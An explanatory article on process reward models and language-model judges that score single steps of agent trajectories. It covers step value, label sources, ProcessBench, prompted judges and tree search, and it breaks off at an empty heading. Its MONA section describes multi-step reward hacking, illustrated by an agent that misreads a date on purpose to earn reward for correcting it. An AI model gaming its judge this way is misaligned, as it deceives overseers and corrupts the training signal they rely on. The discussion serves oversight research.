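# Prompted, fine-tuned and reasoning language models as judges of step value

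## What a judge of step value is asked to do

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling a tool or sending a message, reading the reply, and repeating this until the task ends. Each call or message is a step, and the full sequence of steps and replies in one attempt is a trajectory. A judge of step value is a second model that reads the trajectory so far and scores one step by how much that step helps the rest of the task.

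Developers use the scores in training, as rewards that make the agent more likely to repeat steps that score well. They also use the scores at run time to guide a search, in which the agent proposes several next steps and carries out the one with the highest score. Much of the vocabulary comes from mathematics, where a step is a line or a paragraph of a written solution. Any model that scores single steps is a process reward model (PRM), whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished attempt.

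### A refund in five steps

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund a kettle that arrived broken, and the shop's agent takes five steps. Each illustrative number below is the share of attempts that would end in the right refund if the same agent continued from that point many times.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (before the first step) | 0.60 | |
| 1. Finds the order | 0.70 | +0.10 |
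| 2. Searches old support tickets about this kettle, finds nothing | 0.70 | 0 |
| 3. Misreads the delivery date and tells the customer it is too late for a refund | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 4. Rereads the order, apologizes and confirms that the kettle qualifies | 0.75 | +0.40 |
| 5. Sends the money to the customer's card | 0.95 | +0.20 |

The middle column is the step value. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, knows it as the Q-value and writes it Q(s, a): the final reward to expect after action a in situation s, where s is everything that has happened so far. The right-hand column is the advantage, the change in expected success that the step brings about:

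A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of Q over the steps the agent might have taken at that point. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies these definitions to agents that shop online and play text games. It assumes that the environment reacts predictably and that reward comes only at the end. V(s) then equals the value of the previous step, so each step's advantage is its entry in the middle column minus the entry above it. The advantages of a whole run add up to the total change in value, here 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

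Each of these numbers depends on the agent that continues the task as well as on the step. An agent that always double-checks dates would recover from the mistake in step 3 nearly every time, so the mistake would barely lower its chance of success. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) study this dependence in mathematics in *Rewarding Progress*. A very capable solver can succeed from almost any point and a very weak one fails from almost any point, so neither's success rate differs much between a useful step and one that only restates the question. They recommend measuring progress with a solver of intermediate ability other than the one being trained. Anyone who asks a judge for a step's chance of success therefore has to specify which agent will continue the task.

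A step's value also depends on whether it is scored before or after the reply comes in. Suppose one ticket search in ten turns up an old complaint that settles the matter and raises the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.90. Before the reply, step 2 is worth 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.72, a small gain. After the empty reply it is worth 0.70, which is no gain, even though the search was sensible. This rarely comes up in a written proof, where the solver gets no outside replies, but for agents the judge's instructions have to specify which of the two scores to give.

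### Why score single steps

An outcome reward scores a whole attempt once, at the end. If a model misreads a date in step 3 and corrects it in step 4, and the refund goes through, both steps get the same credit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces this credit assignment problem to sparse rewards. Every step before the end earns zero, so it takes many attempts to work out which steps mattered.

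Human labels show that both failed and successful attempts can mix correct and wrong steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains expert labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories of tool-using agents. In its customer-service conversations, 47.3% of the steps in failed attempts were correct, and 8.0% of the steps in successful attempts were wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers mathematics. In the hardest of its four problem sets, 51.8% of the solutions that reached the correct final answer contained a flawed step.

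There is also a safety reason, because an agent that learns from distant outcomes can learn multi-step strategies that its overseer does not understand. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call the harmful version multi-step reward hacking, where an undesired strategy earns a high return and needs at least two steps working together to do so. For example, the refund agent's training reward might be the sum of scores from a judge that overlooks quiet mistakes but scores visible corrections highly. The agent would then earn 0 for misreading a date on purpose and +0.40 for correcting it. Neither step would look bad to the judge, but together they would earn more than getting the date right the first time.

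MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and it cuts the link between the two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step on its own reward plus all the later ones:

r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …

where γ is a number no greater than 1 that shrinks rewards further off. MONA trains each step on the following sum and nothing else:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

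Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is overseer approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Under this objective, the deliberate misreading earns only its own score of 0, because the +0.40 is credited only to the later correction. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only through the overseer's foresight.

Approval in this sense is an estimated advantage, and a judge of step value is one way to supply it. An estimated step value would work equally well for choosing among steps at a given moment, because it differs from the advantage only by V(s), which is the same whatever the agent does next.

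The overseer must predict a step's value, not let the run play out and score the step by how it ended. If approval depends on what happened after the step, the agent again has an incentive to set things up for later. Rollout labels, which come from continuing the task many times and counting successes, therefore fit this rule poorly. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of building approval by how safe they are. In the most cautious, the overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. They expect a looser version to be right in many cases, where the overseer predicts how useful the step is given that the agent will carry on, without seeing what the agent then does.

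The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on the judge. The method of Setlur and colleagues adds step scores to the outcome reward, so the outcome can still counteract a bad score, whereas under MONA nothing later in the run does so. If the judge marks down the ticket search because it looks like a waste of time, the agent stops searching, even in a shop where searching helps. A plan that is good for reasons the overseer cannot see gets no approval, so the agent has no incentive to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues openly accept this loss. They think MONA could hardly have produced Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which top players took for a blunder before recognizing it as brilliant. In their toy gridworld, better foresight from the overseer made the agent more reliable, though fairly noisy foresight could still work. The agent can also still earn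 reward for a step that merely looks useful to the judge. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose capacity for harm they considered limited.

### Three questions behind one score

A request to "score this step" can mean at least three things: judging whether the step is correct, judging whether it makes progress, or estimating how likely success is from that point.

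The ticket search that returned an empty reply was a correct step, because the agent used the right tool, stated nothing false and broke no rule. It made no progress, and the chance of success after it is 0.70. A judge scoring from 0 to 1 could therefore correctly return 1, 0 or 0.7, depending on whether the person who wrote the instructions meant correctness, progress or chance of success. Step 3 is less ambiguous because it is both wrong and harmful, but the chance of success after it is still 0.35, well above zero.

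Xi and colleagues argue that correctness is the wrong criterion for judging an agent's steps. An agent that clicks the wrong button in a browser can press "back" and lose almost nothing. An agent that has to log in before it can post a comment must leave the page it wants to comment on, a necessary step that looks like a detour. The argument seems right for browsing but is less convincing for actions that nobody can undo, which Fan and colleagues stress, such as sending an email to the wrong person or deleting a file. A plain check for errors is worth having for those actions, whatever else the judge estimates.

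Ranking steps by progress can give a different order from ranking them by likelihood of success when a search compares steps taken from different situations. Setlur and colleagues give an example with two partial solutions, one more promising than the other. The next step from the more promising one lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from the other raises it by 0.20. A search that keeps only the steps with the highest values retains the harmful step and discards the helpful one, because the harmful step started from a better position. Setlur and colleagues propose adding the advantage to the step value, so that a step gets some credit for how much it changed the chance of success.

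In practice, labels often combine these questions. Fan and colleagues had experts label each step +1 if it was correct and moved the task forward, 0 if it was reasonable but had little effect, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent repairs the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. The refund run would be labeled +1, 0, −1, +1, +1. The zeros were the hardest labels for language models to reproduce. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that whether a search was worth making often becomes clear only later, when the agent uses, or never uses, what it found.

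### The kinds of judge

The baseline design is the classifier PRM. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the usual construction. A developer takes a language model, removes the final layer that predicts the next word, and puts in its place a small layer that outputs one number. A squashing function turns this into a score r between 0 and 1. Training compares r with a label y, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

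−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

For a good step, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so the loss penalizes confident errors heavily. The score's meaning depends entirely on the labels. Training on correctness labels produces an error detector, while training on labels that record eventual success produces an estimate of step value.

A classifier PRM is fast because it outputs a score without writing any text. Pan and colleagues list three drawbacks. The score comes with no explanation. A model that classifies each step separately may score later steps highly even though they depend on an earlier error. Retraining a text predictor to output scores can also damage what it learned before, so it performs worse on unfamiliar material. The other kinds of judge keep the text predictor and have it generate text.

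| Judge | Input | Output | Training for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier PRM | Task, trajectory so far, step | A number | Step labels |
| Prompted judge | The same, plus written instructions | A label, score or preference, in text | None |
| Critique-writing judge | The same, usually with instructions | A critique, then a verdict | Example critiques, or rewards for correct verdicts |
| Reasoning judge | The same, plus instructions | A long chain of thought, then a verdict | Sometimes none beyond general training in reasoning |

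The last three rows overlap because a reasoning model can judge with only a prompt or after training to write critiques. The useful distinctions are whether the model was trained to judge and how much it writes before giving its judgment.

Any of these judges can score one step at a time or pick the better of two candidate steps. A comparison ranks the two steps without giving either a value. The ranking is enough to choose the next action, but it doesn't show whether both candidates are bad.

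### How to tell whether a judge is any good

Researchers rarely check a step value directly, because that would mean rerunning the task many times from every step. They test something nearby.

First-error accuracy suits judges that label every step. It is the share of trajectories in which the judge and the human annotators mark the same step as the first error, or both find no error. Fan and colleagues report it alongside step accuracy, the share of all steps labelled correctly. Finding the first error is harder, and the strongest judge in their comparison scored 65.8% on first-error accuracy and 81.6% on step accuracy.

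Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy suit judges that rank alternatives. *RMB* (2024) defines both for whole replies, and *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses them for single actions on WebPRMBench, a test set with one preferred web action and four rejected ones in each case. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the judge ranks the preferred action above a given rejected one. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of cases in which it ranks the preferred action above all the rejected ones. With five actions per case, random scores would get 50% pairwise accuracy and 20% best-of-N accuracy.

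Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy can differ widely. With four rejected actions per case, a judge with 90% pairwise accuracy makes an average of 0.4 errors per case. If each error falls in a different case, the judge fails 40% of cases and its best-of-N accuracy is 60%. If the errors are concentrated in as few cases as possible, it fails only 10%. Best-of-N accuracy, the stricter measure, is the relevant one for an agent that will carry out the top-ranked step. Papers use different names for these measures. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) reports the share of steps at which the preferred action scores highest among five candidates. It calls this step accuracy, but the measure is best-of-N accuracy and is unrelated to the step accuracy of Fan and colleagues.

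Much of the evidence on judges comes from ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve language models, to problems ranging from grade school to Olympiad level. The judge must identify the earliest step that contains an error or declare the whole solution correct. The benchmark asks only for the earliest error because the correctness of later steps is debatable, for example when valid algebra uses a wrong value of x. Three experts had to agree on each label. The benchmark excludes solutions on which no three out of five experts agreed, along with a few other doubtful cases. These made up about 30% of the candidates, so the hardest cases to judge may be missing.

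The ProcessBench score combines two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on error-free solutions, by their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × (flawed × error-free) / (flawed + error-free)

A judge that gets 90% of the error-free solutions and 40% of the flawed ones right has a harmonic mean of 2 × 90 × 40 / 130, or about 55, compared with an ordinary average of 65. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower accuracy, so a judge that approves everything scores 0 even though it gets every error-free solution right. It also doesn't depend on the share of flawed solutions in the test set. The same judge's first-error accuracy, by contrast, would be 50% on a test set with 80% flawed solutions and 80% on one with 20%. Such lopsided judges are common. One classifier PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained reached 90.1% on error-free solutions and 48.0% on flawed ones in the MATH problem set, for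 a score of 62.6.

ProcessBench measures how well a judge assesses correctness, so it can understate the quality of a judge trained to estimate something else. In *DuaShepherd*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained two classifier PRMs from the same base model, one on human correctness labels and the other on rollout labels. The first scored 57.5 on ProcessBench and the second 25.3. But when each picked the best of 64 finished solutions by a fairly weak solver, both chose a correct one 47.2% of the time. The rollout-trained judge was slightly ahead with a stronger solver, 82.0% to 80.8%, and behind with a third, 54.4% to 59.4%. Some of the ProcessBench gap may reflect cleaner human labels. But these rollout labels also count a step as good if any continuation from it reached the right answer, so a wrong step can be labelled good if the solver sometimes repairs the error. Multiplying the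 two judges' scores, so that a step had to look both correct and promising, raised the ProcessBench result to 63.0.

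## Where training labels for step value come from

What a classifier PRM measures depends on its labels. Developers get these labels from human readers, rollouts, a stronger language model, agreement between two of these sources, or expert demonstrations.

### Labels from human readers

The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the labeling process. Labelers read a GPT-4-based model's solutions to problems from the MATH dataset and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to move the solution forward. A step that failed any of the neutral criteria was negative. The labels therefore mainly record whether a step is correct, and only coarsely whether it makes progress.

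In an early phase, labelers rated several alternative next steps at each point and spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. Lightman and colleagues then had them rate whole solutions instead, stopping at the first negative step. This kept labeling cheap, but about 95% of the dataset comes from that later phase and has no labels for what a solver does after a mistake. In the refund example, the agent's recovery in step 4 would have received no label.

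Labelers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test problems before they could start, and the researchers later used hidden test problems to identify labelers whose work had become less accurate. The project collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, and about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after filtering. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed labelers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current judge rated highly, since the judge must have misrated at least one step. In a smaller simulation, where a large judge provided the labels instead of people, a similar selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

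Prices from an unrelated task give a rough idea of what step labels cost. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares human and model labels for hate speech in TikTok comments. The human labels cost $0.083 each, while GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each. At the human price, the labels in PRM800K would have cost about $90,000. They probably cost much more, because checking a step of competition mathematics takes more time and skill than reading a comment.

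### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labelers with a second model, the completer. The completer finishes the solution M times from a given step, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct one. The share of successes estimates the step value:

Q̂(s, a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / M

where r_j is 1 if continuation j reaches the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The method needs no human reader, only problems with answers that a program can check.

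Wang and colleagues turned the estimate into two kinds of label. The soft label is Q̂ itself, and the hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. They labeled about 440,000 solutions using eight continuations per step. They also labeled 160 steps by hand, and the hard labels from four continuations per step matched the human ones 86% of the time.

More continuations made the hard labels worse, because a bad step gets more chances to succeed by luck. If a step leaves a 10% chance of success, at least one continuation succeeds 34% of the time with four tries, 57% with eight and 81% with 16. Soft labels don't have this problem, and they moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew. Judges trained on hard and soft labels still performed about equally well.

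Soft labels are still noisy. The standard error of the estimate is

√(Q(1 − Q) / M)

which comes to 0.125 for 16 rollouts when the true success rate is one half. An estimate of 0.50 is then compatible with true rates from roughly 0.25 to 0.75. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

### From success rates to good and bad steps

Many training methods need a plain "good" or "bad" for each step. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, compare three rules for getting one, as part of a project that trains judges by rewarding correct verdicts. Write Q̂ᵢ for the estimated success rate after step i. A step is good if:

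- **Above-zero rule:** Q̂ᵢ > 0
- **Ratio rule:** Q̂ᵢ / Q̂ᵢ₋₁ > γ
- **Combined rule:** Q̂ᵢ + α Âᵢ > 0

The above-zero rule is the hard label from *Math-Shepherd*. The ratio rule compares each success rate with the one before it, and γ sets how large a drop it tolerates. The combined rule adds a weighted advantage to the success rate, following a proposal by Setlur and colleagues. (*StepWiser* defines a bad step under this rule as one where the sum equals 0, but the sum can also be negative, so "0 or less" is the sensible reading.)

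The advantage Âᵢ in the combined rule is measured for a stronger, hypothetical solver that makes several attempts and keeps a correct one if there is any. With four attempts, its success rate is 1 − (1 − Q)⁴, which can be calculated from the existing rollouts.

Suppose 16 rollouts from the start of a solution succeed 8 times. After steps 1, 2 and 3, the successes are 10, 6 and 0. With γ = 0.8 and α = 0.8, the rules give these labels:

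| Step | Successes out of 16 | Above-zero rule | Ratio rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 → 10 | 0.63, good | 1.25, good | 0.66, good |
| 2 | 10 → 6 | 0.38, good | 0.60, bad | 0.27, good |
| 3 | 6 → 0 | 0, bad | 0, bad | −0.68, bad |

Step 2 does damage, but only the ratio rule labels it bad. Under the combined rule, the imaginary solver's success rate falls from 0.98 to 0.85, and 0.8 times that drop is too small to offset the remaining success rate of 0.38. When a step starts from 10 successes, the combined rule labels it bad only if it cuts them to 3 or fewer, whereas the ratio rule does so at 8 or fewer.

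That strictness makes the labels noisy. If a step changes nothing and the true success rate is one half before and after it, the ratio rule with 16 rollouts at each point still labels the step bad about 28% of the time by chance. Even the drop from 10 to 6 is only about one and a half standard errors.

Xiong and colleagues nevertheless got better judges from the two rules that consider change, at least with their larger model. Critique-writing judges with 7 billion parameters scored 53.8 on ProcessBench with the above-zero rule, 60.5 with the ratio rule and 61.9 with the combined rule. At 1.5 billion parameters, the three rules' scores were within 1.5 points of each other. Classifier PRMs did worst with the ratio rule at both sizes. Results were more consistent in search, where the judges' verdicts determined which steps a solver should discard and rewrite. Both rules that consider change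 beat the above-zero rule there for every type and size of judge, though sometimes only narrowly.

Labeling with the 7-billion-parameter solver took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, nearly three times as long as training the judge. Xiong and colleagues had already reduced the work by teaching the solver to divide its solutions into longer, self-contained steps. With the smaller solver, this cut the number of steps from about 5.5 million to 3.5 million, which still required about 55 million continuations at 16 per step. Xiong and colleagues lacked the resources to include reasoning models, which write far longer solutions, often with more than 150 steps if a program splits them at blank lines.

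### Whose success a rollout measures

Like any step value, a rollout label depends on the policy, meaning the particular solver or agent that continues from the step. A mistake that the policy often repairs therefore gets a good label. In the refund example, the misread date left a 0.35 chance of success. At least one of 16 rollouts would then succeed 99.9% of the time, so the above-zero rule would almost always pass a step that was plainly wrong. Conversely, a correct step gets a bad label if the policy is too weak to finish the problem.

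Setlur and colleagues use this dependence on the policy to design a better reward. Their reward for a step is

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

where π is the solver in training and μ is a separate policy, the prover. The first term is the solver's own chance of success, and the second is the progress that the step makes for the prover. Using the solver as its own prover would add nothing in reinforcement learning, because the standard algorithm already computes the solver's own advantages from the outcomes. Too strong a prover hardly distinguishes a useful step from one that restates the question. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by the success rate of strong provers, the trained solvers learned only to rephrase the question.

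By their analysis, a good prover's advantages differ clearly among the steps the solver might take, but don't rank those steps very differently from the solver's own advantages. In search, most solvers did best with a prover that makes four attempts and keeps the best one. This prover magnifies small differences on hard problems, raising success rates of 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.19 and 0.34. With many more attempts, every rate approaches 1 and the difference disappears.

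The prover can be weaker than the solver. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training both 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter solvers. Step rewards of this kind made training about six times as sample-efficient as outcome rewards alone, and final accuracy was more than 7% higher. Setlur and colleagues recommend using a small rollout budget to sample many different solutions with few continuations each, and a large one to sample more continuations per step, which reduces noise.

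### Labels from a stronger model

A capable language model can also read a solution and mark its errors, as a human labeler would. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares this source of labels with the other two. The team labeled the same 860,000 solutions once with rollouts and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, and used PRM800K for the human labels. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier PRM on each set.

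| Label source | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Accuracy when picking the best of 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Stronger model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The judge trained on human labels detected errors best, with less than a third as much training data. Although its labels covered only MATH problems, it also did best on the two harder problem sets. The judge trained on rollout labels did best on grade-school problems but did poorly on Olympiad problems, where it accepted only 41.3% of the error-free solutions, compared with 97.1% for the judge trained on model labels. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that a completer can reach wrong answers from correct steps and right answers from wrong ones. On a hard problem, a handful of attempts from a correct step may easily all fail.

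ProcessBench tests only correctness, which Zhang and colleagues think a PRM should judge, so a low score is weaker evidence against a judge meant to predict future success. The last column of the table comes closer to testing that prediction, and there the judges' ranking reverses. But the gaps are tiny, and none of the three judges beat taking the most common answer among the eight solutions, which was right 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also warn that this test inflates the scores of judges that accept bad reasoning behind a correct answer.

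They also tried stricter cutoffs for the rollout labels, requiring more than one, two or up to seven successes out of eight. Performance fell as the cutoff rose. This is consistent with the good results of the ratio rule in *StepWiser*, because that rule compares a step with the position just before it, while a fixed cutoff penalizes every step of a hard problem, even harmless ones.

Labels from a model carry over the model's weaknesses. The judge trained on them was lenient. On grade-school problems, it accepted 99.0% of the error-free solutions but found the error in only 44.0% of the flawed ones. Reasoning models give better labels but cost more to run because they write a great deal before they answer. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, lower this cost by using a reasoning model to label only the solutions whose scores from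 the judge in training are uncertain. Their judge has many small output layers on a shared base. The reasoning model labels a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average score is too close to the middle or the output layers disagree. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method matched the result of labeling everything, at half the cost.

### Keeping only labels that two sources agree on

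Rollouts and model labelers tend to go wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them is evidence that a label is correct. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where both sources placed the first error at the same step, about 40% of 860,000. A judge trained on these solutions did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the model labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

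*Athena* (2025) applies the idea to two completers, one weak and one strong, and keeps only the labels they agree on. A strong completer can reach the correct answer despite a wrong step, and a weak one can fail after a correct step, so a label they agree on is less likely to reflect the completer's ability. In a check on 50 sampled problems, this filter clearly improved label accuracy.

Filtering reduces the amount of training data needed but not the labeling effort, because both sources label every solution and the developer then discards many of the results. Duan and colleagues estimate that the rollout-and-model labels behind Qwen's released judge took more than 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) generated tokens. They estimate that their own selective method takes 6% as many, and it scores slightly better on ProcessBench. Keeping only the labels on which both sources agree may also favor easy cases,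 leaving the judge with few training examples of steps that are hard to assess.

### Pairs taken from demonstrations

A recorded expert run offers a label that requires no rollouts. At each point, the expert's action becomes the preferred one, and a model proposes other actions that serve as the rejected ones. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the usual loss for training on such pairs:

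−log σ(f(u) − f(v))

Here f is the judge's score, u is the preferred step, v is the rejected one, and σ converts the difference between their scores into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred step scores 1 higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower.

Collecting the demonstrations takes the most effort, since generating a few alternatives per step is easy. The method's main weakness is that it assumes every alternative is worse than the expert's step, which can be wrong. An expert might find the customer's order by its number while the model proposes to search by email address, which works just as well. The training pair would still train the judge to score the email search lower. Someone can check for such cases by hand, or remove alternatives that lead to the same result as the expert's step.

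The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every action available at one moment leaves the loss unchanged. As a result, the judge's scores at different moments needn't be comparable.

### Why rollouts are harder for agents

A partial mathematics solution is only text, so a program can continue it 16 times from step 5 by copying the first five steps into 16 prompts. To continue the refund run 16 times from step 4, a developer has to restore the shop's database, the login session and the conversation each time, and a person or another model has to play the customer. Step 5 of the refund run sends money, so a developer can't repeat it 16 times in a live shop. A simulated shop avoids the harm, but the labels then measure success in the simulation.

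The number of actions needed to label a run grows roughly with the square of its length. Suppose a run has T steps, the developer starts M rollouts after each step, and every rollout ends at the original length. Labeling the run then takes M × T(T − 1)/2 further actions. With 16 rollouts per step, that is 240 actions for a 6-step run and 19,600 for a 50-step run, and each action may have to wait for a web page or a program. One shortcut is to use binary search to find the first step from which no rollout succeeds. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues describe such a method, OmegaPRM, for mathematics. It would need to test only about six points in a 50-step run, but it wouldn't produce the success rate after every step that the ratio rule needs.

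Developers can at least preserve the information needed to label steps later. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends releasing agent runs as episodes that others can replay, including states, failures, retries and the test that decides success. Datasets of clean, successful runs omit the mistakes and recoveries that show which steps mattered. Pairs from demonstrations have the same gap, because an expert rarely ends up in the bad situations that a weaker agent does. Human labels are still important for agents, and AgentProcessBench relies on them entirely.

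### What each kind of judge needs

Classifier PRMs need the most labels. Judges that write critiques can be trained with fewer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues note that ThinkPRM, for example, learns from a limited set of step labels. A prompted judge needs no training labels, but its developer still needs some trusted labels to test whether it works.

| Judge | Labels for training | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
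| Classifier PRM | A label for every step, often across hundreds of thousands of solutions, or pairs of preferred and rejected steps | Rollouts, a stronger model, agreement between the two, humans or demonstrations |
| Prompted judge | None, but a sample of labeled steps for checking | Humans |
| Critique-writing judge that learns from examples | Example critiques, plus step labels to select those with correct verdicts | A stronger model for the critiques; humans or filtered automatic labels for the verdicts |
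| Critique-writing judge that learns from rewards | Step labels or pairs, with no example critiques | Rollouts, as in *StepWiser*, or demonstrations |
| Reasoning judge | None if the developer only prompts it; otherwise the same as a critique-writing judge | Humans for checking; any of the above for training |

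## Prompting an ordinary language model to score steps

A prompted judge has no training labels to define what its score means, so its instructions must define this. They also determine the form of its answer.

### What goes into the prompt

Most judging prompts contain the task, the steps and replies so far, the step in question and a rubric, meaning written criteria for the score. For the refund agent, a short prompt could look like this:

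```
Judge the next step of a customer-service agent.

Task: {the customer's request}
Shop rules: {refund policy}
History: {earlier steps and the replies to them}
Proposed step: {step}

The agent has not carried out this step yet. If it does,
the same agent will go on to finish the task.

1. Summarize where the task stands, using only the history.
2. Check the step's order numbers, dates and amounts
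   against the history.
3. Predict what the step will change.
4. Estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that the customer
   ends up with the right refund.

A sensible search may find nothing. Ignore how long or
confident the agent's explanation is.
End with "Score:" and the number.
```

A program fills in the curly brackets. The two sentences below the proposed step clarify "chance of success" by specifying that the score comes before the reply and that the same agent will continue the task. Instruction 2 is meant to catch errors like the misread delivery date, which the judge can spot because the order is in the history.

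The score comes last because a language model generates text in order, so an analysis can only influence a score that follows it. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025) notes that, for this reason, earlier search methods usually had the judge write a rationale, which they then discarded.

The format of the history limits what a judge can detect. Many web judges read an accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons, links and other elements on a page. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which even its trained judge preferred hovering over a to-do link to clicking it. Hovering did nothing on that page, but the tree did not show this. In another case, the judge approved a click on element 6780 because the agent's explanation mentioned the right menu option, but that option was element 6678.

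Rubrics can separate questions that a single score would combine. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) prompts the judge to assess separately whether an action had its intended effect on the screen and whether it served the plan. A click on the wrong button can pass the first test and fail the second. The judge also sees later steps as evidence. This helps it score steps like the ticket search, but MONA rules it out.

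Even a careful rubric leaves some cases ambiguous. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, gives the example of a code edit that adds a feature but introduces a bug. A judge asked whether the edit made progress can reasonably answer either yes or no.

### Scoring steps singly, in pairs or all together

Scoring each step separately gives every step its own number, which training usually needs. The drawback is that coarse scores often tie.

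A pairwise prompt avoids ties by forcing a choice. Zhang and colleagues show the model two proposed actions with the agent's reason for each, and ask it to summarize the page, list weighted criteria, compare the actions and then choose the better one. To pick from five candidates, they run a knockout tournament, which takes four comparisons instead of the ten needed to compare every pair. The best action has to win at most three comparisons to be picked, so a knockout is slightly less strict than best-of-N accuracy, which requires four wins.

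A judge can also rank all five candidates in one call. This uses the least compute because the model reads the history only once, but it has to distinguish between more candidates at once. In both pairwise and list prompts, the order of the candidates can affect the result. Developers can randomize the order, or run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the compute.

### Turning the answer into a number

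The simplest method is to read the number that the judge writes. Another is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Will this attempt succeed?", and use the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible answers:

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This score gives finer distinctions than a written verdict, but it can be computed only if the model's provider reveals the probabilities. It also works less well after a long analysis, which often settles the answer and pushes the probability close to 0 or 1.

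A third method is to sample several judgments and average them. Suppose a judge can answer "success" (1), "on the right track" (0.5) or "failure" (0). If 20 samples contain 3, 12 and 5 of these answers, respectively, the score is (3 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.45. Its standard error is about 0.07, compared with 0.31 for a single sample. Averaging reduces random variation between samples, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the samples share.

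### Scoring the pages that a search reaches

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, used this kind of average to guide a web agent through simulated shopping, classifieds and forum sites. The search works as follows:

1. The agent, built on GPT-4o, proposes up to five actions on the current page.
2. The search carries them out and puts the resulting pages in a queue.
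3. It takes the most promising page from the queue, and the judge scores it from the task, recent screenshots, earlier actions and the web address.
4. The agent proposes actions on that page, and the process repeats until a score passes a threshold or the judge has scored 20 pages.
5. The agent goes to the highest-scoring page and continues from there.

New pages enter the queue with the score of the page they came from, because scoring them immediately would require more backtracking. To return to an earlier page, the program resets the whole site and replays the actions that led there.

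The judge uses the three answers in the example above, averaged over 20 samples. Its rubric defines success separately for finding information, reaching a page and changing content. For example, a product review that the agent has written but not posted counts as a failure.

Search raised the agent's success rate on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena from 18.9% to 26.4%. Koh and colleagues then varied the judge on 200 of the tasks:

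| Judge guiding the search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one sample | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 samples | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 samples | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

Each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the upward trend is more reliable than any single gap. The success check in the last row gives no credit for partial progress, yet it beat the best prompted judge by 6.5 points, so better judging could have improved the agent further.

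The averaged score is only a rough step value. A page labelled "on the right track" in every sample scores 0.5, whether the agent has one easy step left or ten hard ones. The search also must try actions before scoring their results, so it is as unsafe in a live shop as rollouts.

### Predicting the outcome before scoring it

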